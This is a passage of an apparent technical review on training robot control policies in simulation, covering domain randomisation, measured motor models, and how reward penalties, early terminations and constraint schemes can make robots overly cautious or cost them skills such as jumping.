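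He and Deng (2026), in *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, studied this kind of task in simulation. A Franka arm pushed a peg 30 mm into a hole tilted by about 17°, with friction between 0.6 and 1.1 that the policy could not observe. Each attempt had a force limit between 6.5 and 9 N. The policy corrected the peg's position, chose how fast to advance, and requested a stiffness gain, which the controller kept within a permitted range.

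Before training, He and Deng measured the effect of stiffness by making 21 attempts at each fixed gain. Every attempt succeeded. Raising the gain by about a fifth, from the lowest value to the highest, hardly changed the median peak force but increased the 95th percentile by 1.30 N. Stiffness seems to have mattered mainly in the worst contacts, although the 95th percentile of 21 attempts depends on only one or two of those attempts.

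The trained policy inserted the peg without exceeding the force limit in 85.8% of attempts, compared with 50.1% for a fixed gain in the middle of the range. It also adjusted its speed to the force limit, as its reward encouraged, within an allowed range of half to one and a half times a nominal 15 mm per second. A needlessly low force limit would therefore tend to slow the work. He and Deng warn that a conservative controller may also fail to overcome contact resistance. They trained all their learned policies with the same range of friction, so the study does not show how a harsher range would have changed force or speed.

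Policies trained in simulation can insert parts on real robots without excessive force. *InsertAnything* (2026) trained policies entirely in simulation, with force feedback, and used them on real holes with clearances as small as 0.02 mm. When the robot's estimate of the hole's position was wrong, the policies raised the success rate and lowered the peak contact forces. One policy, trained only on a simulated hexagonal part, succeeded in 95% of attempts across eight real tasks it had not trained on.

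### Hands that measure or correct their force

A robot hand that can sense force does not always have to grip hard enough for the most slippery surface. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) gave a multi-fingered hand simulated touch sensors and estimated the torque at each joint from its motor current. In training, the researchers dropped objects of random mass, size, shape and friction into the hand's palm. Without further training, the real hand then followed commands for a specified grip force and turned objects in its grasp. An operator can therefore set the grip force of such a hand to 3 N, for example, instead of relying on the force that the training conditions favoured.

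Another approach is to correct the policy on the real hand. *ReDex* (2026) starts from policies trained in simulation with randomised objects and controller gains, and notes that real friction, weight and wear still differ from the simulated values. A person can physically correct one compliant finger while the original policy keeps controlling the others. The system works out which joint targets would have produced the corrected movement and uses them to train a new policy that also responds to force. This can adjust a grip that is too hard or too weak without re-estimating the friction coefficient, but the original policy must already be able to perform most of the task.

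## Wide randomisation, and measured models as the alternative

Engineers who are unsure of a friction coefficient, a motor's strength or a delay can use domain randomisation instead of choosing one pessimistic value. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average return over the randomly drawn parameters ξ:

J_avg(π) = E over ξ of J(π, ξ)

Here J(π, ξ) is the policy's return in the simulator with parameters ξ. Worst-case training instead scores a policy only by the simulator in which it does worst:

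J_worst(π) = min over ξ of J(π, ξ)

A policy trained to maximise average performance can fail in some simulated conditions if gains in others outweigh the failures. Those gains don't count when the policy is trained to maximise worst-case performance, so a single very weak simulated motor can determine how the robot moves with every other motor.

### A jump with unknown motor strength

Suppose a robot comes to a gap that it can clear if its motors deliver at least 90% of their nominal strength. As in the earlier example, the reward is 10 for a successful jump, −20 for a failed one and 4 for walking around. The simulator draws each robot's motor strength uniformly from a range centred on the nominal value, and the policy cannot detect that strength.

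| Range of motor strength | Simulated robots that clear the gap | Average return from jumping | Choice under the average objective | Choice under the worst-case objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 100% | 10 | jump | jump |
| ±15% | 83% | 5 | jump | walk around |
| ±20% | 75% | 2.5 | walk around | walk around |
| ±40% | 63% | −1.25 | walk around | walk around |

A real robot with nominal motors would clear the gap every time. Yet widening the range from ±15% to ±20% makes a policy trained on the average objective lose this skill, even though the average simulated motor is exactly as strong as the real one. The caution comes from the width of the range, combined with a penalty for falling that is larger than the reward for a successful jump.

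A policy that knew its motor strength would do better. In the ±20% range it would jump in the 75% of cases where it could clear the gap and walk around in the rest, for an average return of 8.5. Without that knowledge, the best it can do is always walk around, for a return of 4. In general, for a single decision with action a and reward r,

E over ξ of [ max over a of r(a, ξ) ] ≥ max over a of [ E over ξ of r(a, ξ) ]

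The left side is the return when the policy can choose a different action for each simulator, and the right side is the return when it must use the same action in all of them. The difference, 4.5 in this example, is the return the policy loses without information about which simulator it is in.

### How memory reduces hedging

A policy can recover part of that difference if it uses its recent actions and sensor readings. For example, a torque of 20 Nm on a leg with an inertia of 0.2 kg·m² speeds it up by 2 rad/s in 20 milliseconds, ignoring gravity and friction. If the motor is 20% weaker than nominal, the leg gains only 1.6 rad/s. The policy can tell the two motors apart by comparing the command with the resulting change in speed, but not from the current joint speed alone.

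A common way to train such a policy starts with a teacher that receives the true simulator parameters. A student that receives only the recent history then learns to imitate the teacher. Randomisation is still necessary because the student has to train on many kinds of robots to learn how they differ.

Memory helps only if the robot's recent motion reveals the property that matters. A motor that has lost a fifth of its peak torque may perform normally during a walk, because walking never needs the peak. When the robot reached the gap, its policy would still have to hedge between a weak motor and a healthy one, unless the robot had already made a hard push-off.

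### What randomisation cost Laikago

In an early measurement of this kind of caution, Xie and colleagues (2020) trained trotting policies for the four-legged Laikago robot with and without randomised dynamics. Randomisation varied the robot's mass by 20%, its inertia by 50% and its stiffness gain from 20 to 60, and added a delay of up to 20 milliseconds. The top trotting speed was 1.1 m/s without randomisation and 0.9 m/s with it, both in simulation and on the real robot. The policies had no memory of past readings, so they had little chance to infer the actual dynamics and move less cautiously.

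Randomisation did not reliably make the robot more robust in exchange. The researchers also randomised a pacing policy without a body-speed reading and the stiff trotting policy with a gain of 160, and put both through the same simulated disturbance tests as before. The table gives the greatest disturbance each version survived:

| Disturbance | Pacing, not randomised | Pacing, randomised | Stiff trot, not randomised | Stiff trot, randomised |
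|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass | 18 kg | 9 kg | 18 kg | 8 kg |
| Sideways push | 22 N | 13 N | 18 N | 12 N |
| Delay | 12 ms | 38 ms | 17 ms | 41 ms |
| Uphill slope | 4° | 4° | 10° | 12° |
| Downhill slope | 7° | 9° | 5° | 1° |

Only the tolerated delay rose substantially in both designs. The pacing policy carried half as much added mass after training with varied masses. Some of the other differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. The pacing policy and the stiff trot both failed on the real robot, with or without randomisation.

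Laikago's real delay was under 4 milliseconds, so much of the extra tolerance was unnecessary. When the researchers randomised only the delay, the delay the policy could tolerate rose from 17 to 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot. They recommend randomising only the properties that tests have shown to cause trouble. But they did not report a top speed for the delay-only policy, so it is unclear whether this approach avoids the loss of speed.

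### Ranges that are too narrow

Too little randomisation can also hurt. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* compared three sets of ranges for TOCABI, the 100 kg humanoid:

| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link masses | ±20% | ±40% | ±60% |
| Motor torque per ampere | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Greatest delay | 5 ms | 10 ms | 15 ms |
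| Error in forward speed | 0.345 m/s | 0.201 m/s | 0.265 m/s |

The policies trained in one simulator, and the comparison appears to come from a test in another, MuJoCo. The large error with the narrow ranges probably arose because the policy relied on details of the first simulator that the second did not share. The researchers attribute the loss with the wide ranges to conservative behaviour. Sideways and turning errors hardly changed.

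The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact values. Elsewhere, the paper gives an average speed of 0.42 m/s for randomised policies commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s under nominal conditions. That implies an error of at least 0.38 m/s, almost twice the table's error for the reference ranges. The speed error also does not show whether the robot walked too slowly or merely unsteadily. A second preprint listing with the same title appears to be the same paper, not an independent replication.

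The TOCABI policy had a form of memory, but it was still less accurate with the wide ranges than with the reference ranges. Memory can reduce the performance loss from wide randomisation without eliminating it.

### Measuring the joints instead

Much of the uncertainty in a randomised range is about quantities that engineers could measure, as Miller and colleagues did for Spot's motor limits. In the jumping example, an engineer who measured the motor strength to within 5% could train the policy over a ±5% range, and it would jump.

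Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, measured the joints of ANYmal with a method they call PACE. They suspended the robot so that its legs swung freely, and moved all the joints back and forth at a frequency that rose from 0.1 to 2 Hz. The method needs only about 20 seconds of joint-angle recordings and no torque sensors. It models each joint as

I · α + d · ω = Kp · (a − θ + b) − Kd · ω + τ_f

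where α is the joint's acceleration, I its effective inertia, d its damping, b a fixed error in its angle and τ_f its friction torque. The gains Kp and Kd, target a, angle θ and speed ω are those of the PD controller. Each joint has four unknowns, and the whole robot shares one unknown delay, which makes 49 numbers for twelve joints.

The researchers replayed the recorded commands in 4,096 simulated copies of the robot and used CMA-ES, the search method from the Spot study, to find the parameter values that best reproduced the recorded angles. The search took 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card. This method cannot estimate the controller gains as well, because doubling the inertia, damping, friction and both gains together leaves the motion unchanged. Engineers therefore have to know the gains beforehand.

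On a single motor with known weights attached, the fitted inertia was within 2 to 15% of the calculated value. On a complete robot, Tytan, it was about four times what the researchers expected from the motor and its control software. They attribute the difference partly to a computer model that underestimated the leg's inertia. A fitted inertia can therefore compensate for errors elsewhere in the simulator, which is useful for training but makes the fitted value a less reliable measurement of the motor.

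Bjelonic and colleagues then trained ANYmal without randomising its joints or masses. When commanded to walk at 1 m/s, the robot averaged about 0.85 m/s, the same as with a neural-network motor model that required torque measurements. A policy trained without any motor model failed, and a crane had to catch the robot. Bjelonic and colleagues did not test a widely randomised policy for comparison, so the experiment shows that measuring a robot's dynamics can replace randomising them, but not how much agility this preserves.

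In their endurance test, ANYmal D's cost of transport, the energy used per unit of weight and distance, was 1.27 on a running track, compared with 1.86 for the older ANYmal C under an earlier policy. The researchers credit part of the saving to straighter knees, which they say became possible because the fitted model made dynamics randomisation unnecessary. The comparison gives only a rough indication of the benefits because the robots differed and the newer one ran at 10 °C, the older one at 26 °C.

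Even with a measured joint model, a policy can still exploit errors in other parts of the simulator. ANYmal ran at about 4 m/s in simulation but peaked near 3 m/s in reality, because the simulator left out the battery's 32 A limit. The researchers still describe this as the fastest reported run by an ANYmal, so the policy was useful despite the omission. Including the limit would have given a better estimate of the robot's top speed.

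### A learned motor model for throwing and lifting

Some motors do not fit a short formula. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) used a Unitree B2, a 60 kg quadruped, with an arm mounted on its back. The arm has harmonic drives, which are compact gears with a high reduction ratio. Their friction is nonlinear, and their response lags and depends on the preceding motion, so motor current does not reliably indicate the torque they deliver.

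The researchers trained a small neural network to correct the simulated arm. The network receives the last 100 milliseconds of position and speed errors at a joint and outputs an extra torque for the simulator to apply. Because the correct extra torque was unknown, they trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it more the closer the simulated joint angles came to the recorded ones. All the arm joints shared one network, which made better use of the data.

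To compare ways of modelling the arm, the researchers fixed it to a base and trained a throwing policy with each:

| Model of the arm | Result on the real arm |
|---|---|
| Unmodified simulator | Unstable, failed to throw |
| Randomised gains, friction and inertia | Unstable |
| Randomisation, with conditions inferred during the motion | Unstable |
| Fitted friction, damping and inertia | Threw, but transferred less well than the learned correction |
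| Network trained on torques estimated from current | Threw, but transferred less well than the learned correction |
| Learned correction | Longest throw, closest to simulation |

The problem with randomisation here was instability rather than excessive caution. The researchers varied the parameters of a formula that left out some of the real arm's behaviour, so even a wide range might not have included anything like the real arm. Inferring the conditions during the motion did not help either, probably for the same reason.

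Fey and colleagues' complete robot threw a 100 g ball about 20 m, slightly further than in simulation. It also lifted a 4.5 kg dumbbell above its body and held it for more than five seconds. The arm could not lift even half that weight upright by moving between two poses, so the policy learned to tip the body backwards and swing the weight up.

The robot was less successful at pulling loads. It dragged a cart with 113 N of resistance for 10 m but moved one with 230 N only about half a metre. The researchers had also limited the arm's simulated power, because the real arm shuts down to protect itself when it draws too much.

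During development, the athletic motions broke two links of the arm and bent a third, and the researchers had to reinforce it. A setting that seems too strict given the motors' strength may therefore be protecting a weak part of the structure. An engineer needs to know the strength of both the links and the motors before relaxing such a setting.

### Corrections learned from humanoid motion

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, corrected the policy's actions instead of the motor torques. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to copy human movements, ran the policies on the robot, and recorded its motion with cameras and onboard sensors. They then trained a second network that adds a correction Δa to each recorded action a, so that the simulator reproduces the recorded motion:

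next state = simulator(s, a + Δa)

The correction network earns reward when the simulated motion matches the recording and is penalised for large corrections. After the network is trained, the original policy trains further in the corrected simulator and then runs on the robot without the correction. For example, if the simulated motors are too strong, the correction weakens the leg actions, so the policy has to learn a jump that works with weaker motors.

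In principle, the same method can strengthen a simulated motor that is too weak. But the correction changes the target angle, so it cannot raise the torque above a hard limit in the simulator. If that limit is too strict, engineers would have to remove it separately.

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with random noise on the actions, to test whether the learned correction did more than add useful variety. In a second simulator, moderate noise improved on the original policy, but the average body-position error was still at least 150 mm, compared with 126 mm for the learned correction. The largest mismatches were in the ankles and knees, and equal noise on every joint cannot reproduce that pattern.

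Measuring the wrong parameters can make a simulator less useful. For the hardest movements in one sim-to-sim test, fitting the body's mass, its centre of mass and the controller gains gave a position error of 186 mm, compared with 175 mm without fitting. The learned correction reduced the error to 129 mm.

The researchers estimated that correcting all 23 joints would take more than 400 recorded motions. During data collection, fast movements overheated the motors and two G1s broke, so the researchers corrected only the four ankle joints. On the real robot, this lowered the position error from 61 to 50 mm in a kick and from 159 to 112 mm in a balancing move that was not in the data. The G1 also performed several jumps, but the position errors measure how accurately it copied a movement, not how high or far it could jump.

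### Adapting the policy after deployment

*FADA* (Xie, Sobanbabu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the simulator unchanged and adjusts the policy to the conditions the robot meets. It divides the policy into two networks. A planner predicts the sensor readings the robot should have over the next six steps, about 0.12 seconds, and an execution network chooses the action that should produce them. On a slope or with a heavy load, the intended motion often stays much the same while the necessary action changes.

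The researchers run the robot for about two minutes in the new conditions and then retrain only the execution network. For each moment in the recording, they train the network to predict the robot's action from the readings that followed. This works even if the robot moved badly, because the training examples only need to record what each action did.

After retraining, the Unitree G1 walked along a slope in four of five attempts, up from one. The Booster T1, another humanoid, pulled a 6 kg laundry basket in all five attempts, also up from one. A conventional policy with memory failed every attempt at both tasks. On three other hardware tasks, retraining lowered the tracking error by an average of 27%. With so few attempts, the exact success rates are uncertain, but the results suggest that inferring conditions from memory is not always enough.

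Tests on a simulated arm showed why the division helps. Adding 5 kg to the wrist changed the planner's joint-angle error by only 7%, even though training had used at most 1.5 kg. Retraining the execution network then reduced the error in the hand's position by about 24%.

The method doesn't restore lost skills because the planner stays frozen. If wide randomisation has taught the planner never to attempt a jump, two minutes of walking will improve the robot's walking, but the planner still won't attempt jumps.

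### The case for wide randomisation

Those who favour wide randomisation point out that a measurement describes the robot on the day someone made it. Gears wear, motors heat up, people add equipment, and the robot walks onto surfaces that nobody tested. Bjelonic and colleagues acknowledge that temperature and ageing shift the values they fit. None of these projects abandoned randomisation entirely:

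| Project | Data from the real robot | What training still randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Bjelonic and colleagues | About 20 seconds of joint angles, with the legs in the air | Floor friction, pushes and terrain |
| Fey and colleagues | Roughly 10 minutes of arm movement | Leg motors, masses, floor, delay and pushes |
| Gao and colleagues | 100 movements recorded with motion capture | A basic set of properties, in the first stage of training |
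| *FADA* | About 2 minutes in each new condition | Payload and other properties, in the first stage of training |

The TOCABI study provides good evidence for training with unfamiliar disturbances. It treats a change in a simulator parameter as an extra torque at the joints. For instance, adding 0.1 kg·m² of inertia to a joint accelerating at 50 rad/s² has the same effect as 5 Nm of torque opposing the motion. Ordinary randomisation can produce only the torques that the simulator's formulas allow. The researchers therefore gave half of the simulated robots a small neural network with random weights, which turned the robot's current state into extra torques of up to 50 Nm per joint. They drew new weights for every episode.

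They then fitted the real TOCABI with different feet that added 3 kg to each leg, put extra batteries on its body, and had it walk onto a soft gym mat 6 cm thick. Every policy trained with ordinary randomisation fell, while every policy trained with random torques crossed the mat. The random torques did not make the robot over-cautious either. In the nominal sim-to-sim test, the forward-speed error was 0.134 m/s with random torques and 0.201 m/s with ordinary randomisation. This suggests that the kind of disturbance can matter more than the width of the ranges, and that leaving half of the robots undisturbed may help preserve normal walking.

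Robustness does not always require randomised dynamics, though. A policy trained without randomisation or added loads let the real Laikago robot trot with an extra 10 kg, because it continually corrected the robot's motion from sensor readings. This was a moderate trot, and a sprinting or jumping robot has less time and torque to spare for corrections.

How quickly conditions change also matters. A new payload usually stays on for a while, so the robot has time to adapt. In simulation, the T1 had trained with loads of up to 6 kg. Under a 20 kg load, it completed 43% of the commanded steps before failing. After it collected two minutes' worth of data and was retrained, it completed 94%. At 30 kg it fell too soon to collect useful data. A robot crossing a patch of ice doesn't have two minutes to collect data either, so its policy needs to be trained for slippery floors beforehand.

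Because wear is slow, an engineer can measure the robot again as it ages, which can be better than training the policy for years of wear in advance. Suppose the jumping robot's motors measure within 5% of nominal strength, but the engineer allows for another 10 percentage points of wear. If the simulated strengths are spread evenly from 85 to 105%, only 75% of the simulated robots clear the gap, and the policy walks around it again. If the engineer instead repeats the measurement before wear exceeds 2 points, the range is only 93 to 105%, and every simulated robot clears the gap. With PACE, each repeat would take about 20 seconds of robot data and up to a day of computing, plus the time to retrain the policy.

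## Penalties and early endings that make standing still pay

Even a simulator built on accurate motor and floor measurements can produce a robot that shuffles or doesn't move. Engineers often limit torque, speed or jerkiness through penalties in the reward function, or by ending the episode when the robot breaks a rule. The simulated robot can still move fast, but doing so may earn less reward than moving slowly or standing still.

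### How a penalty outgrows the reward

A common reward for following a commanded speed c is exp(−(c − v)²), where v is the robot's actual speed. It equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. Suppose the reward function also deducts 0.2v², to stand for penalties on torque and joint speed that grow as the robot runs faster:

r(v) = exp(−(c − v)²) − 0.2v²

Setting the slope of this function to zero gives the condition for the best speed:

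2(c − v) · exp(−(c − v)²) = 0.4v

| Commanded speed | Best speed | Reward at the best speed | Reward at the commanded speed | Reward for standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.83 m/s | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 2 m/s | 1.63 m/s | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 3 m/s | 0.002 m/s | 0.0001 | −0.80 | 0.0001 |

When the robot is commanded to move at 1 m/s, the penalty makes it move slightly slower than that. When the command is 3 m/s, running at full speed earns a reward of 1 for tracking but loses 1.8 in penalties. An intermediate speed doesn't help, because any increase beyond 0.002 m/s lowers the reward.

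As the command rises to about 2.47 m/s, the best speed climbs to nearly 2 m/s, then drops abruptly to about 0.03 m/s just above that command. An engineer who tested the policy only at a command of 2 m/s would see a robot that runs a little slowly and would have no warning that it stops at a command of 3 m/s.

Doubling the weight of the tracking reward raises the best speed for the 3 m/s command to 2.7 m/s, but training may not reach that speed. A robot that starts from rest loses reward as it speeds up, and the reward only begins to rise again at about 1.5 m/s. If the command stays 1 m/s ahead of the robot's current speed, going faster increases the reward up to 3 m/s.

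### Robots that stopped moving

Shin and colleagues ran into both problems while training Hound to run at 6.5 m/s. Their tracking reward had the same exponential form, and their penalties included the squares of joint torque and joint speed. When the command was too far from the robot's current speed, the robot stopped, which avoided a fall that would have ended the episode. The penalties also grew at higher speeds, making the robot increasingly likely to stop following the command.

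The researchers changed both the commands and the weights. Three-quarters of the episodes started from rest, and in these the command rose gradually over the first second. The others continued from the end of an earlier episode, with a new command within 2 m/s of the old one. They also raised the weights on forward speed and turning as training went on. They did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.

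For BlackPanther2, whose commands reached 12 m/s, the tracking reward for a robot at rest could be as low as exp(−144), or less than 10⁻⁶². Tao and colleagues explain that small tracking weights produce policies that stay stationary to avoid penalties, while large ones make the robot attempt impossible commands and become unstable. Changing the weight alone may therefore not solve the problem, so they adapt the command schedule during training. When they instead changed the commands at a fixed acceleration of 2 to 4 m/s², training collapsed. However, their policy trained on uniformly drawn commands still ran fast, so commands far from the robot's current speed do not always lead to standing still.

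Cassie's researchers feared that heavy smoothness rewards would keep the robot from jumping, but they report no measurements of a policy that failed this way. The smoothness rewards are highest when torques, accelerations and changes between actions are zero, so a motionless robot collects nearly all of them. While Cassie was first learning to jump, the researchers set the weight on changes between actions to zero. They raised it to 10 in the later stages, after the robot had learned the basic movement.

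In the test in *Grow Your Limits* that moved the action penalty into the reward, Smith and colleagues used a standard penalty on the square of each action. The policy earned a high return without walking forwards, so the return alone would have suggested that training had succeeded.

APRL kept its penalty out of the reward, so penalties on future steps did not lower the predicted value of walking. It also did not penalize small actions, and the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

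### How early endings favour caution

Training programs usually end an episode when the robot falls, and the robot then loses all the reward it could have earned later. Suppose standing earns 0.5 per step and running earns 1, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. Standing indefinitely is worth 0.5/0.01 = 50. If a running robot has a probability p of falling at each step, running is worth

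1 / (1 − 0.99 · (1 − p))

The expected return from running drops below the 50 earned by standing when p, the chance of falling at each step, exceeds about 1%. At 50 steps per second, that is an average of one fall every two seconds, and a robot just learning to run can easily fall more often. Training then favours standing, even though a runner that never fell would earn 100.

If penalties outweigh rewards at most steps, the opposite problem arises, and the robot earns more by falling early. Engineers can prevent this by adding a constant reward for every step the robot survives, but a robot that stands still also collects that reward.

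Ending episodes early can also discourage standing still. Researchers training the robot Cassie ended an episode if the height of its feet differed too much from an example motion. The example for jumping lifted the feet 0.5 m. Without this rule, the robot tended to stay mostly on the ground, especially early in training. The researchers later loosened the rule so that the robot could find movements beyond the example.

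### Limits that end future reward only some of the time

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, developed a less severe way to enforce limits, called constraints as terminations. When the robot exceeds a limit, it loses its future reward with a probability that depends on the size of the violation. They trained Solo-12, a light quadruped whose motors should not exceed 3 Nm. For a joint that reaches 3.5 Nm, the calculation works as follows:

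1. Measure the violation, which is 0.5 Nm.
2. Divide it by a running average of the largest recent violations of that limit. If this average is 2 Nm, the result is 0.25. Results above 1 count as 1.
3. Multiply by the maximum probability set for that limit. With a maximum of 0.25, the result is 0.0625.
4. Repeat this for every limit and keep the highest probability, δ.
5. Multiply the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ.

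As a formula,

δ = max over i of [ pᵢ · min(cᵢ / cᵢ,max, 1) ]

where cᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, cᵢ,max the running average, and pᵢ the maximum probability.

Ten steps with this violation would leave the robot with 52% of its later reward, or 88% if the maximum probability were 0.05. The simulation itself continues, so the policy can learn to get back within the limit. Because the method's second step compares each violation with recent ones, the same excess torque also reduces later reward more as the robot gets better at staying within the limit.

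The researchers compared this method with two stricter versions in simulated walking on flat ground. One removed all future reward after any violation. The other still scaled the probability with the size of the violation, but set its maximum to 1 for every limit. Policies trained with either version earned no reward.

The robot had more than 60 limits, and at the start of training it always broke at least one. Even if it stayed within each of 60 limits 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would stay within all of them in only about 5% of steps, so it would receive too little reward to learn which movements were useful.

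In the version that worked, the maximum probability stayed at 1 only for collisions of the knees or body and for foot forces above 50 N. For the other limits, it rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot could break these limits at first while exploring and then learn to keep within them. Its average return was 683, and it exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. An existing method for training with limits had an average return of 593 and exceeded the torque limit 8% of the time. Chane-Sane and colleagues report no run in which the lower probabilities stayed fixed, so the experiment shows the benefit of softer enforcement but not how much raising the probabilities during training added.

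They also tested policies on the real Solo-12, with 40 attempts at each obstacle. Some limits concerned style, such as keeping the body within 0.1 rad (about 6°) of level. The researchers compared applying these limits everywhere with applying them only on flat ground. They also tried counting any error above 0.2 m/s from the commanded speed as a limit violation.

| Training | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform |
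|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style limits everywhere | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Style limits on flat ground, reward for speed | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% |
| Style limits on flat ground, speed as a limit | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% |

The platform was about as high as the robot's body, so the robot had to tilt to climb it. A style limit that suited flat ground therefore kept the robot from climbing on rougher terrain.

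When training only rewarded speed, the robot often would not climb the stairs sideways. When training treated speed as a limit instead, not climbing violated that limit, and the success rate doubled. The robot also exceeded its torque limit more often, on average 1.7% of the time, up from 0.5%. The researchers suggest that it was more likely to explore unsafe behaviour to complete the task.

### Strict limits introduced gradually

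Some violations leave a robot no chance to recover. In *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation*, Kim, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) trained a robot the size of a child's bicycle to do a front flip. Too much current would trigger a protective shutdown, and a hard landing could break the robot, so they ended the episode outright when it exceeded limits on landing speed, mechanical power, joint angle, motor torque or wheel speed.

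So that this wouldn't stop the robot from learning, they started with loose limits and tightened them as it improved. They enforced only the joint-angle limits at first and added the others later. The robot learned the flip in two rounds. In the first, it imitated a simulated flip from a table to the ground in which the robot's body hit itself. In the second, it imitated the improved motion from the first.

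The success rate dropped suddenly each time the limits tightened. By the end of training, it reached 93% for policies that imitated the improved motion and 49% for those that imitated the original. Joint-angle violations were the most common cause of failure, because the robot had to fold almost to the limit to spin fast enough, then unfold quickly to land. A gradual schedule may therefore also need a good example motion.

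The final policy performed front flips on two real robots, with about 0.8 seconds in the air. This shows that strict limits on the finished motion can still allow acrobatics. The researchers did not train a policy with the final limits from the start, so they did not measure how much the gradual tightening helped.

### Penalty weights that change during training

The weights can also change from moment to moment. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, introduced ROGER, a method that increases penalties as a robot approaches a limit and reduces them when it moves away. For each limit, it divides an estimate of the current penalty by the limit and squares the result. The sum of these squares, capped at 1, is Δ. The weight on the main reward is then

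λ₀ = 1 − Δ

and the penalties share the remaining weight in proportion to their squares.

Suppose a robot may roll and pitch by up to 0.2 rad, and its estimated tilts are 0.1 rad in roll and 0.06 rad in pitch. Dividing each tilt by the limit and squaring the result gives 0.25 and 0.09, so forward speed gets a weight of 0.66, roll 0.25 and pitch 0.09. If the roll reached 0.2 rad, speed would get no weight. The estimates include a margin for random exploration, so the penalties outweigh the speed reward before the robot is likely to cross the limit.

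In simulation, a 60 kg Unitree B1 quadruped learned to walk at 0.6 m/s with ROGER, but only about 0.3 m/s with a carefully chosen fixed penalty. A robot trained without penalties walked about as fast as the ROGER robot but tilted by more than 30°, three times the limit. The ROGER robot broke the tilt limit only once in 50,000 steps, so most of the speed lost with the fixed penalty was avoidable.

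The researchers then trained a real B1 from scratch. It completed five trials of about an hour each without falling, and reached 0.3 m/s after roughly 40 minutes. On flat ground, it took fairly short steps and barely lifted its feet. The researchers say this kept it stable while it was still trying random variations, and that longer, higher steps would have been more likely to exceed the tilt limit.

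The robot also learned a different, hopping gait when the ground required it, on a field of steps 4 to 10 cm high. Training there had to start from trotting on the spot with the feet lifted higher.

Adapting the weights cannot restore a skill that requires going past a limit. If the pitch limit were 0.2 rad, a robot that has to pitch by 0.3 rad to climb a platform would get no credit for forward speed during the climb. An engineer would have to change the limit, at least on that terrain.

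### Rewarding arrival instead of speed

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), at ETH Zurich and Nvidia, changed the task instead of the penalties. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, they gave ANYmal a target 1 to 5 m away and the time remaining to reach it. The task reward was zero for the first five seconds of a six-second episode. During the last second, it was

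1 / (1 + d²)

where d is the robot's distance from the target in metres. The reward lasted a full second so that the robot had to stop there in a stable position. With a shorter period, policies learned to leap or lean towards the target at the last moment.

A reward for matching a commanded speed discourages jumping, because a robot may need to pause, leap and then recover its balance to cross a gap. With a command of 1 m/s, the exponential tracking reward falls from 1 to 0.37 whether the robot stops or leaps at 2 m/s. The arrival reward isn't reduced in either case, as long as the robot gets there in time. The penalties then mainly determine which of the successful routes and gaits it uses.

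A large enough penalty can still outweigh the reward for completing the task. Suppose the robot has five seconds to travel 3 m, with the earlier penalty of 0.2v² per second. Walking at a steady 0.6 m/s incurs a total penalty of 0.36, so arriving gives a net reward of 0.64, compared with 0.10 for staying put. If the penalty rate were five times larger, the total penalty would be 1.8, and the robot would score higher by staying almost where it started.

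Rudin and colleagues trained policies on one type of terrain at a time and found the hardest version each could cross in simulation at least 95% of the time. They compared three task rewards, using the same penalty weights:

| Obstacle | Reward for matching speed | Reward for closeness throughout | Reward for arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step height on stairs | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
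| Gap width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The arrival policy crossed gaps eight times as wide as the speed-tracking policy could, even though the test favoured speed tracking by passing that policy if it travelled 4 m and then crashed. Changing the task reward was enough to produce a much longer jump, but an engineer who saw the speed-tracking policy fail at a 0.2 m gap might have blamed the simulated motors.

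The change also reduced shuffling. Policies that track speed tend to take many small steps, which keep the body's speed steady. The arrival policy took larger steps without the usual extra reward for time the feet spend in the air.

However, the new reward had a side effect. The training algorithm gives less weight to later rewards and penalties, so the robot can reduce the weighted penalty for walking by waiting first. Suppose each time step has 1% less weight than the one before, at 50 steps per second. Walking 3 m steadily over five seconds has a penalty of 0.36 before weighting and 0.13 after. Waiting two seconds and then walking at 1 m/s raises the unweighted penalty to 0.60 but lowers the weighted penalty to 0.11.

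ANYmal's policies learned to wait until the last moment and then run to the target. To counter this, the researchers deducted 1 from the reward whenever the robot moved slower than 0.1 m/s while more than 0.5 m from the target. Early in training, they also rewarded movement towards the target, because a robot that never arrived had little to learn from. They removed this extra reward once the policy earned half of the maximum task reward.

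On the real ANYmal, the policies jumped a 0.6 m gap and climbed a 0.55 m box, though the climb needed external motion-capture cameras. Training was less reliable than with speed tracking, and changing the random seed could make a run fail. Each policy also learned to walk in only one direction relative to the robot's body, so the robot had to turn around before it could go back.

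## Parkour training that relaxed the rules

With the arrival reward, ANYmal no longer had to match a commanded speed. Parkour training, in which robots learn to climb, leap and vault over obstacles at speed, has relaxed other rules too. It has let simulated robots pass through walls, choose their own direction and kneel on the edges of boxes. Most of the projects described here kept the limits that protect the motors, and some added new rules.

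### Obstacles that become solid later

Zhuang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Parkour Learning*, let simulated robots move through solid objects. They worked with the Unitree A1 and Go1 and trained a separate policy for each of five skills: climbing onto a box, leaping a gap, crawling under a bar, tilting to squeeze through a slit, and running. All five policies used the same form of reward at each step:

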